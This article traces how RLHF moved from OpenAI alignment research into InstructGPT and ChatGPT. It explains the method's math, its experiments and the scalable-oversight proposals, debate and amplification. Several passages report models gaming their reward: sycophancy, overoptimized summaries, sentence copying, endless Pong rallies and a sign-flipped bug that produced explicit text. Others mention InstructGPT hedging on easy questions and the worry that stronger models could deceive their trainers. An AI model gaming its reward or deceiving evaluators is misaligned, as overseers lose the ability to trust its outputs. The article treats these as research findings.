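# How RLHF Became a Commercial Technique and What Became of OpenAI's Alignment Team

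## What is RLHF, and why did alignment researchers build it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People look at pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model toward outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form of the method in 2017. OpenAI used it in 2022 to make InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions, and then ChatGPT. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes RLHF as the central method for adapting the most advanced language models, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard.

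The people who built RLHF at OpenAI were safety researchers who wanted a first step toward controlling AI systems more capable than people. They saw the method as one component of something larger. OpenAI's alignment team turned the method into a product technique. In July 2023 the company announced a new team, Superalignment, and gave it four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. People who know this history disagree about whether RLHF's commercial success helped or hurt the research its inventors cared about most.

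### Alignment and the making of a language model

Paul Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and later ran its language-model alignment team. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he wrote that an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. He gave the example of a human assistant who buys apples without knowing that their employer prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because they were trying to please the employer. The definition covers motive but not knowledge or skill. Christiano admitted that it was imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, or how to pin down what a person wants.

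*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines the alignment problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. (Jan Leike was then at DeepMind, and took over OpenAI's alignment team after Christiano left in 2021.) By this definition, a chatbot that ignores an instruction is misaligned, regardless of its internal workings. Faults in present products therefore count as alignment problems, as do the failures that researchers expect from future systems more capable than people. Research on those future failures is the long-horizon alignment agenda. Much of the dispute is about how far work on present faults advances that agenda.

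A language model begins as a base model, a neural network that engineers train only to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more targeted set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers that people wrote or chose. Post-training covers all training after the base model, and is also the name of the OpenAI team that does this work for ChatGPT and for the API, the interface through which outside developers use the models.

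*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that training a model to imitate human examples does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym. It also teaches the model to copy the poor examples along with the good ones.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it examples to copy. The model, called a policy, tries something and receives a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The rules of Go or an Atari game supply the reward, but most of what people want has no built-in score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula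 often produces behavior that satisfies the formula but isn't what people want. They proposed that people define the task by recognizing good attempts. People could not score every attempt, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. The researchers therefore trained a second model to predict people's judgments and used its predictions as the reward. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

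### From comparisons to rewards

Stiennon and colleagues applied the procedure to summarizing Reddit posts. They began with a model given supervised fine-tuning on summaries users had written of their own posts. For each post, they collected summaries from this model and other sources, and paid labelers to say which of two was better. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

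The comparisons go to train the reward model. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for a given summary of a given post. The number means little alone. What counts is the gap between two of them:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Christiano, Leike and colleagues compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

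Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will prefer A 73% of the time. Training checks such predictions against what labelers did, using a loss, a measure of error that the training algorithm reduces:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons

The loss on this pair is about 0.31 if the labeler chose A and about 1.31 if the labeler chose B. In the second case, the algorithm changes the reward model to shrink or reverse the gap between the two scores. After tens of thousands of these corrections, the scores rank summaries roughly as the labelers would.

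Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The full reward also contains a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here x is the post and y is the summary. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained writes that summary, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model it started from does. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for drift. If β is 0.1 and the log-probability ratio for summary A is 5, the policy is about 148 times as likely as the starting model to write it. The penalty is then 0.5, which reduces the score of 1.2 to a reward of 0.7. At a log-probability ratio of 10, the reward would be 0.2, no better than the reward for summary B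 at its original probability.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, when they might otherwise collapse into a single type. It also keeps them close to the outputs that the reward model saw in training. Outside that range, the policy can keep raising its score while its summaries get worse, a failure known as overoptimization. Developers can repeat the cycle, with labelers comparing outputs from the newly trained policy.

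Neither formula contains a term for truth. The reward model predicts which answer a labeler would pick, and Casper and colleagues point out that training on approval lets a model exploit any gap between what is good and what people rate as good. One example is sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them because people rate such answers well. Better instructions and more careful labelers can narrow the gap, but only if a careful labeler can tell a good answer from one that just seems good.

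### Why start with a method that would not scale?

The inventors of RLHF said while they were building it that they expected that condition to fail, and this was part of why they went ahead.

When Wiblin (2017) interviewed Dario Amodei for *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, OpenAI's safety team consisted of only Amodei and Christiano, with a third researcher due within weeks, in an organization of about 55 people. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, argued for working on practical problems that give researchers feedback today and whose solutions they can extend as machine learning develops.

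Christiano (2023) gave a more specific rationale in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible strategy for alignment was to have people, perhaps with AI help, rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train the model toward highly rated actions. He expected simple versions to run into trouble and possibly prove unworkable, because consequences are hard to evaluate and an AI might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. One remedy that interested him was iterated amplification, which gives the human evaluator AI assistants.

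Before 2017, Christiano could interest few people in those difficulties. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they weren't concerned about what might go wrong later. No one could build the remedies either, because those also had to learn from expensive evaluations. Christiano worked on RLHF to remove both obstacles. A working version would show that the basic approach was practical and provide the machinery for the more difficult approaches.

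Christiano published this recollection after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous and some people in AI safety had begun to blame him for it, but papers from the period support his account. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that natural language is particularly important when an agent must communicate with a human to help the human supervise it better, and they cited proposals for doing this. Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they were partly motivated by longer-term concerns about misalignment. Christiano says he had planned to have a prototype of amplification running on language models around the end of 2018, a date he later called far too optimistic.

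Christiano gave more general reasons for building RLHF, too. Warnings that RLHF will someday fail persuade few people if nobody has built it. Building it also tests those warnings, which he thought safety researchers were accepting on weak arguments. In the process, the researchers learn how to get an idea working in practice.

An obvious objection is that if the whole approach cannot work for superhuman systems, a first step is no use, and success with the easy version hides this. Christiano granted that the argument would be powerful if its premise were true, but he disputed the premise. He argued that nearly all the reasons for expecting failure apply to systems beyond human level, and that nobody has shown how far beyond. He called it an open empirical question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. His defense is reasonable, but it makes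 the value of RLHF as alignment research depend heavily on whether researchers took the next step.

### Helping people judge what they cannot judge alone

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorted tasks by how a person can supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and imitation is enough for these. RLHF suits tasks that a person cannot perform but can recognize when they are done well. For a third group, a person cannot tell whether the result is right even after seeing it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gave the examples of economic policy and the security of a large computer network. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of an AI safety podcast, Christiano gave the example of an infrastructure bill, where a person shown two drafts by an AI would find it very hard to say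 which was better. He also described RLHF as the most basic technique available, one that needs an operator who can tell which of two behaviors is better.

Both 2018 papers open by stating that human judging can fail when a task is too complicated for people to evaluate. Leike and colleagues wrote that unaided humans cannot solve such tasks with reward modeling, their name for the same basic method. Casper and colleagues later called the problem fundamental, meaning that improving RLHF cannot fully remove it. They cited an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Methods that use AI to help people judge such work are called scalable oversight, and OpenAI and DeepMind researchers proposed three of them in 2018.

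In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of the current model and combining the replies. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, so it can help with harder questions in the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei got this to work on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program, not a person, split the questions, so the experiments did not show whether people can split up real problems.

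In debate, two models argue against each other in front of a human judge. Asked where to go on vacation, one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, the second answers that an expedited one takes two weeks, and they continue until the judge can decide. The judge follows only one line of argument out of the many possible ones. The method depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues called central and left to experiment. In the idealized mathematical version, a judge with modest computing power can use debate to settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the original scheme assumed that the honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras identified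 this weakness in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) and designed new rules under which far fewer steps are enough. Researchers are still studying debate, as in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

Recursive reward modeling applies RLHF in layers. People first train assistants on narrow tasks they can judge themselves, then use those assistants to evaluate a model doing something harder, and repeat. For example, to train a model that writes fantasy novels, a person might rely on assistants that summarize the plot, trace the characters and check the prose. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes in one layer grow in the next.

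Of these schemes, recursive reward modeling draws most directly on plain RLHF, which is its bottom layer. Debate needs a learned model to replace the human judge when there are too many debates for people to evaluate, and Irving and colleagues proposed training it with the method from the 2017 work. The amplification experiments used imitation, though the researchers suspected that many important applications would use a learned reward. So Christiano's claim that the harder methods share the ingredients of RLHF holds up, though more strongly for some methods than for others. But progress on RLHF is not the same as progress on the harder methods, and Christiano warned against equating the two.

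### Four things a product could absorb

That warning applies to what happened at OpenAI. The claim that product training absorbed the company's alignment research may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

It may mean that the technique became a routine part of post-training, whoever carries it out. It may mean that researchers who once designed experiments on oversight now spend their time on labeling instructions and the next release, or that they move to product teams or leave the company. Or it may mean that the group's research questions changed. These changes can happen separately. A company can adopt a technique while its inventors go on to study debate, researchers can pursue the same questions after changing teams, and a team can take up new questions while keeping its name and most of its staff.

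At OpenAI, applied and longer-term alignment work became separate efforts. Christiano says that after the summarization work, some of his team began applying the results in production, and that this effort split off under Ryan Lowe. Christiano's team also began work on simple settings where people needed AI help with parts of a task. In 2022, one half of the alignment team, called practical alignment, aligned OpenAI's best current models. The other half, called scalable alignment, studied problems those models did not yet pose.

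There are two rival claims about how commercial success affected the long-horizon agenda. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had wanted aligned systems to cost no more and perform no worse than the alternatives, because any such handicap (an "alignment tax") tempts developers to skip alignment. RLHF went further and made the product better. One claim is that this protected the long-horizon research, because a team that had produced something the company needed could ask for staff, computing power and access to the best models, and use some of these for problems with no product use. If so, resources for that work should have grown as RLHF became more valuable, and should not have been cut when a product launch needed them too. The other claim is that RLHF's success shifted the team toward product work, because every improvement to the current model had an immediate use and a deadline, while research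 on future systems had neither. In that case, hours and people should have moved toward current models even while the official agenda stayed the same.

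## How did human-feedback training go from video games to OpenAI's default model?

The first experiments with RLHF in its modern form had no commercial use. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used it to teach simulated robots to move and software agents to play Atari games, both standard tests for reinforcement learning. By January 2022, the default model on OpenAI's API was a language model fine-tuned on human feedback. Much of the work in between concerned who gave the feedback and whether their judgments matched what the researchers wanted.

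### Robots and Atari games

Christiano at first considered having a program give the feedback instead of a person. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

The judges, mostly contractors, read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. They usually picked the better clip within five seconds. The agent had no access to the task's real score. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents either on the choices of a program that had access to the score or on the score itself.

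On eight simulated-robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real score. With one robot, human feedback worked better than the program's feedback. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn. The seven Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results were uneven. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, and the agent beat one that learned from the game's own score. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

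The researchers also tried tasks that had no score. In less than an hour, they used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. They estimated that training an agent on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 human judgments would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. These estimates undercut the common view that human evaluations were too expensive to use for training.

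In one variation, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent maximized that part. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

### The first language models

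Christiano wanted to try language next. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, built a prototype on an older kind of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI at about that time, wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate. Christiano says Irving was more convinced than he was that language was the most important place to study alignment. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because other OpenAI researchers were developing the language model GPT-2 at the same time.

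The team finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In the easier experiments, the model continued a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and labelers chose the best of four continuations. Training on 5,000 such choices was enough for labelers to prefer the fine-tuned model's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time.

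Summarizing was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. These numbers worried the researchers, who looked at what the model was doing and found that it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers liked the model's summaries slightly less than those from a method that simply copied the first three sentences.

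Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for why labelers preferred copying. The first was that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they judged 26 of the model's Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 from a model fine-tuned only with supervised learning. But accuracy alone did not explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to good human summaries. The second explanation was that copying is quick to check, so a labeler who mainly looked for it could work fast. Researchers and labelers picked the same summary out of four only about 40% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and random choice would give 25%.

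The reinforcement learning had worked as designed, and the model had learned to produce what labelers rewarded, but the labels were faulty. Continuous data collection had made the problem harder to notice, because labelers were judging a model that kept changing and their labels went into training before anyone could check them properly.

A software bug showed how literally this method trains a model to maximize its reward. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce the text people would rate worst. It also reversed the penalty for drift in a way that kept the writing fluent. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem when it had finished.

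In 2019, before OpenAI had a language model to sell, Ziegler and colleagues called human feedback on language important "both from a capability and safety perspective". So researchers already expected the method to make models more useful.

### Better labels

Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team, at one point called Reflection. The team returned to summarizing Reddit posts, using larger models in the style of GPT-3. Stiennon and colleagues now collected comparisons in large batches, which left time to check them between rounds of training. They also gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered questions in a shared chat room. The gap between labelers and researchers closed, with labelers agreeing with researchers on 77% of comparisons and researchers agreeing with each other on 73%. The task had also become easier, because labelers chose between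 two summaries instead of four.

The team collected about 65,000 comparisons. It measured each model by how often labelers preferred its summary to the one the Reddit user had written. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback scored 61%, while a model ten times as large with only supervised fine-tuning scored 43%. Some of the gain came from the models learning to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for human-feedback models by about 5 percentage points, but labelers still chose the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, though they had trained only on Reddit posts.

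Stiennon and colleagues also measured overoptimization by training several policies against an early reward model, relaxing the penalty for drift by different amounts, and asking labelers to judge the results. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, the reward model's predictions kept rising while labelers' ratings fell, and eventually people tended to reject the summaries it scored highest.

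RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on summaries by ordinary Reddit users, but the team did not test it against fine-tuning on skilled writers' summaries at the same cost. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days (days of work for one specialized processor), and labelers spent thousands of hours on the data. The team could not afford to have people write an equivalent amount of excellent summaries for a supervised model to imitate.

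### Production work and harder problems

According to Christiano, this project refined the method until it seemed ready for production. The team then split its work between OpenAI's product and tasks that people could not easily judge on their own.

The main project on such tasks was *Recursively summarizing books with human feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A model summarized short passages of a book, then summarized those summaries, and repeated this until it had covered the whole book. Labelers could judge a single step without reading the whole book. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), cites the book project as a case with some of the difficulties of aligning superhuman systems, because people struggle to evaluate a book summary directly. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021)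 used human feedback to train a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. The model quoted the pages it relied on, and labelers could check its answers against the quotes.

The book paper has seven authors, five of whom also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper: Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe, Jan Leike and Christiano. In 2021, at least, a researcher on the team could contribute to both the product and research on scalable oversight, though author lists do not show how anyone divided their time.

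Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical work, and Leike took over the team. Lowe ended up leading the production effort, which Christiano says "spun out into a different team". The InstructGPT paper describes the project as joint work by OpenAI's Alignment team and names Lowe and Leike as the team leads. Lowe later described a short-term alignment team that worked on current models, separate from longer-term work. These accounts fit together if the production group had become a separate team within alignment. That would mean alignment researchers carried out the first commercial application themselves.

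### From completing text to following instructions

OpenAI opened GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, to outside developers in 2020. It was a base model, so it did not reliably do what people asked. Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more writing assignments, including one about a child and one about a young man. Developers got around this by presenting a task as text to complete. To get a summary, they might write several articles, each followed by its summary, then add a new article and let the model continue.

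The idea of applying RLHF to this product came soon after its launch. Arize, a company that makes AI monitoring software, interviewed Ouyang and Lowe in *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*. Lowe said that Christiano wrote the original proposal while he managed the alignment team. Ouyang said the team wanted to make models "more in line with what we want", not necessarily better, though they sometimes improved as a side effect.

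The project needed realistic instructions, but customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions because it handled them badly. The team therefore asked labelers to invent prompts, some of them based on the uses people had described when applying for API access. It used these to train a first model by supervised fine-tuning alone. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company released an early version in January 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with the models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. The team used their prompts to train the next models, after removing personal information and limiting each customer to about 200 prompts.

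OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge the outputs, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. It chose people who did well on a screening test for recognizing sensitive content and ranking outputs as the researchers did. Training then followed three steps.

1. Labelers wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by labelers.
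2. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This step used about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers.
3. PPO trained the model from step 1 against this reward model, on about 31,000 more prompts, all from customers.

Labelers ranked several responses at once, which produced far more data than comparing one pair at a time, since four responses contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36. But pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted its training data too closely and predicted new cases less well. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. They used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for every size of InstructGPT, because larger ones were unstable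 in training.

To test how well reward models could predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of new labelers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

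During training, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed the order for the final evaluations, writing that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. They explained that teaching a model when to refuse a user involved difficult design decisions, which they left for later work. As a result, the reward used to train the first commercial RLHF model reflected a customer's priorities more than the researchers' own.

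### What the training improved

The team tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples designed to help it follow instructions, labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

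These comparisons measure the whole procedure, including the examples that labelers wrote. To judge the contribution of reinforcement learning, it is better to compare InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model that stopped after supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time. This test is not quite even, because the comparisons in steps 2 and 3 gave InstructGPT human data that the supervised model never had.

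A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Both findings make it less likely that the models had learned only the tastes of the 40 original labelers or the style of one set of prompts.

InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41% of the time) on tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Most versions did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, though the smallest did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its size. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it had no advantage, and when instructed to be as biased as possible, it produced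 more toxic outputs than GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

InstructGPT hedged on some easy questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. They suspected that the labelers had therefore rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to favor it. InstructGPT also sometimes accepted false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories.

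InstructGPT's ability to handle tasks that were rare in its training data had more bearing on future systems. The data was about 96% English and included very little programming, yet the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. The researchers hoped this meant that it had learned to follow instructions in general, which would matter because people cannot supervise a model on every task it will perform. They gave examples but did not measure the effect.

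This training took far less computing power than training GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning took 60, or about 1.6% of the GPT-3 figure. Even with experiments and labeling included, Ouyang and colleagues put the total cost at a fraction of GPT-3's. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones. A company could accept that argument even if it had no interest in aligning superintelligence.

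### Measuring the alignment tax

The training made InstructGPT better at customers' requests but worse at several academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax."

They reduced it by adding a second goal to the reinforcement learning. Besides writing responses that the reward model liked, the policy had to keep predicting text from GPT-3's original training data:

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β × log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] over responses to customer prompts + γ × average of log π_RL(text) over pretraining text

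The first part is the reward with its penalty for drift, as in the summarization work. The second part, weighted by γ, increases with the probability the policy assigns to ordinary text from the pretraining data. The team set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pieces of pretraining text for every response the policy generated.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples. Higher is better on every test.

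| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On these figures, the fix recovered most of the loss and left the model better than GPT-3 at HellaSwag. It worked less well when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.53 on DROP, RLHF alone scored 13.08, and the mixture scored 15.23. The model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 15.79, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the drop.

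The researchers also tried a stronger penalty for drift on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, so it does not directly protect skills that those prompts rarely use. The pretraining text covers a much wider range of skills.

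Customers may hardly have noticed the alignment tax. Classification and question answering, which academic tests tend to measure, made up only about 18% of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Adding the pretraining data also made little difference to labelers' preferences. OpenAI therefore had an easy choice with InstructGPT, because customers wanted the aligned model and it did worse mostly on tasks they cared less about. The case is weak evidence about what a company would do if alignment made a product worse at the things people pay for.

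### Whose preferences, and which problems?

Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that they had aligned GPT-3 with particular people rather than with human values in general. The labelers supplied the examples and rankings. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases. OpenAI's customers determined which tasks the model practiced, and for most of the project they came off a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group toward the company's own networks. The researchers also pointed out that a customer's interests can conflict with those of its users. A business may want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

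OpenAI's researchers thought the model's greatest limitation was that it usually did what users told it, even when this could cause harm. It did this because it had been trained to put helpfulness first.

They also conceded that improving current systems meant "not directly facing alignment problems that occur only when aligning superhuman systems". But they argued that work on real products shows quickly which techniques succeed and keeps alignment researchers up to date with the rest of machine learning. They added that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems, including debate and recursive reward modeling. This was Christiano's original rationale, and there was now a working product behind it. The product showed that RLHF worked at the level of GPT-3, but it did not test the parts of those proposals that help people judge what they cannot judge alone.

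Ouyang and Lowe described that missing part in the interview with Arize. Ouyang gave the example of a model that reviews computer code. A contractor might need a long time to judge the review, or might be unable to judge it, and would then need help from other AI systems. Lowe said that the training optimizes for outputs that sound good to people, and that a more powerful model might find deceptive ways to score well. Lowe did not think models had reached that point.

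In a footnote to the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues distinguished their work from ordinary product development by its purpose. Companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before releasing them, they noted, but they do it to make a model perform well for their own use, not to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems. The data, the training steps and the finished model could look the same in either case, which is why the technique could pass so easily from alignment research into routine product training.

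### The default model

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API. It wrote that this was the first time its alignment research, which it had pursued for several years, "has been applied to our product". Customers had been able to use beta versions for about a year, so this was more a change of default than a first release. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022), published in Fortune the same day, described the launch as progress on getting AI systems to do what people want.

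OpenAI said in a footnote to the announcement that it had trained the default models on the same human feedback data as the paper's models, but with a "similar but slightly different" method that it would describe later. The paper's win rates are therefore good evidence that this kind of feedback improved GPT-3, but they don't measure the default models themselves.

OpenAI suggested thinking of the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach with clever prompts. On that view, RLHF added little new knowledge or skill, but it let people use the model's existing abilities by simply typing a request, which had obvious commercial value. Chat made up only 8.4% of the customer prompts used for the reward model, and ChatGPT was still ten months away.

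In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* described the API as a useful environment for that research because it showed how well alignment techniques worked on tasks customers would pay for. Customers on average already preferred InstructGPT to the base models, but OpenAI said it was still "quite far from fully aligned": it sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, was not always truthful and did not reliably refuse harmful tasks.

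## Who built ChatGPT, and what became of the alignment team?

In 2022, while OpenAI's alignment team worked on instruction-following models for API customers, another group at the company, led by cofounder John Schulman, was building a chatbot. Schulman had introduced PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, and was one of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors, though not one of its nine primary authors. Manke, who interviewed him for UC Berkeley, described his group as the reinforcement learning team. ChatGPT used the alignment team's method and data, and several alignment researchers contributed to it, but their team did not run the project.

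### A chatbot on the side

Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the chatbot grew out of WebGPT, the model that answered questions by searching the web. People usually want to ask follow-up questions, and a model sometimes needs clarification, so the next version had to hold a conversation. Google had already described the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman thought of them as mainly for fun, because they took on personas and could not help with a task like reorganizing code.

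His team started from GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022, and spent most of the year on the chatbot. They soon found it was good at helping with code. They also let it browse the web, but later put less emphasis on browsing because the model's built-in knowledge was already so broad.

In mid-2022, OpenAI gave instruction following, which had begun in the alignment team, a higher priority than the chat project that became ChatGPT. Schulman called instruction following the "flagship" reinforcement-learning effort because OpenAI was selling those models. OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022 and first fine-tuned it with the instruction-following methods. Some of the model's answers were amazing and others were made up or unhinged, but it excited people at OpenAI so much that they forgot about chat for a while.

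Schulman's team kept working on the chatbot and eventually mixed its own data with the instruction-following data. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it called the chatbot a "sibling model" to InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected data. For supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's side of conversations and could use suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT dataset into dialogue and added it to these conversations.

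To train the reward model, OpenAI used conversations between trainers and the bot. It picked one of the bot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them. It repeated the whole training process several times.

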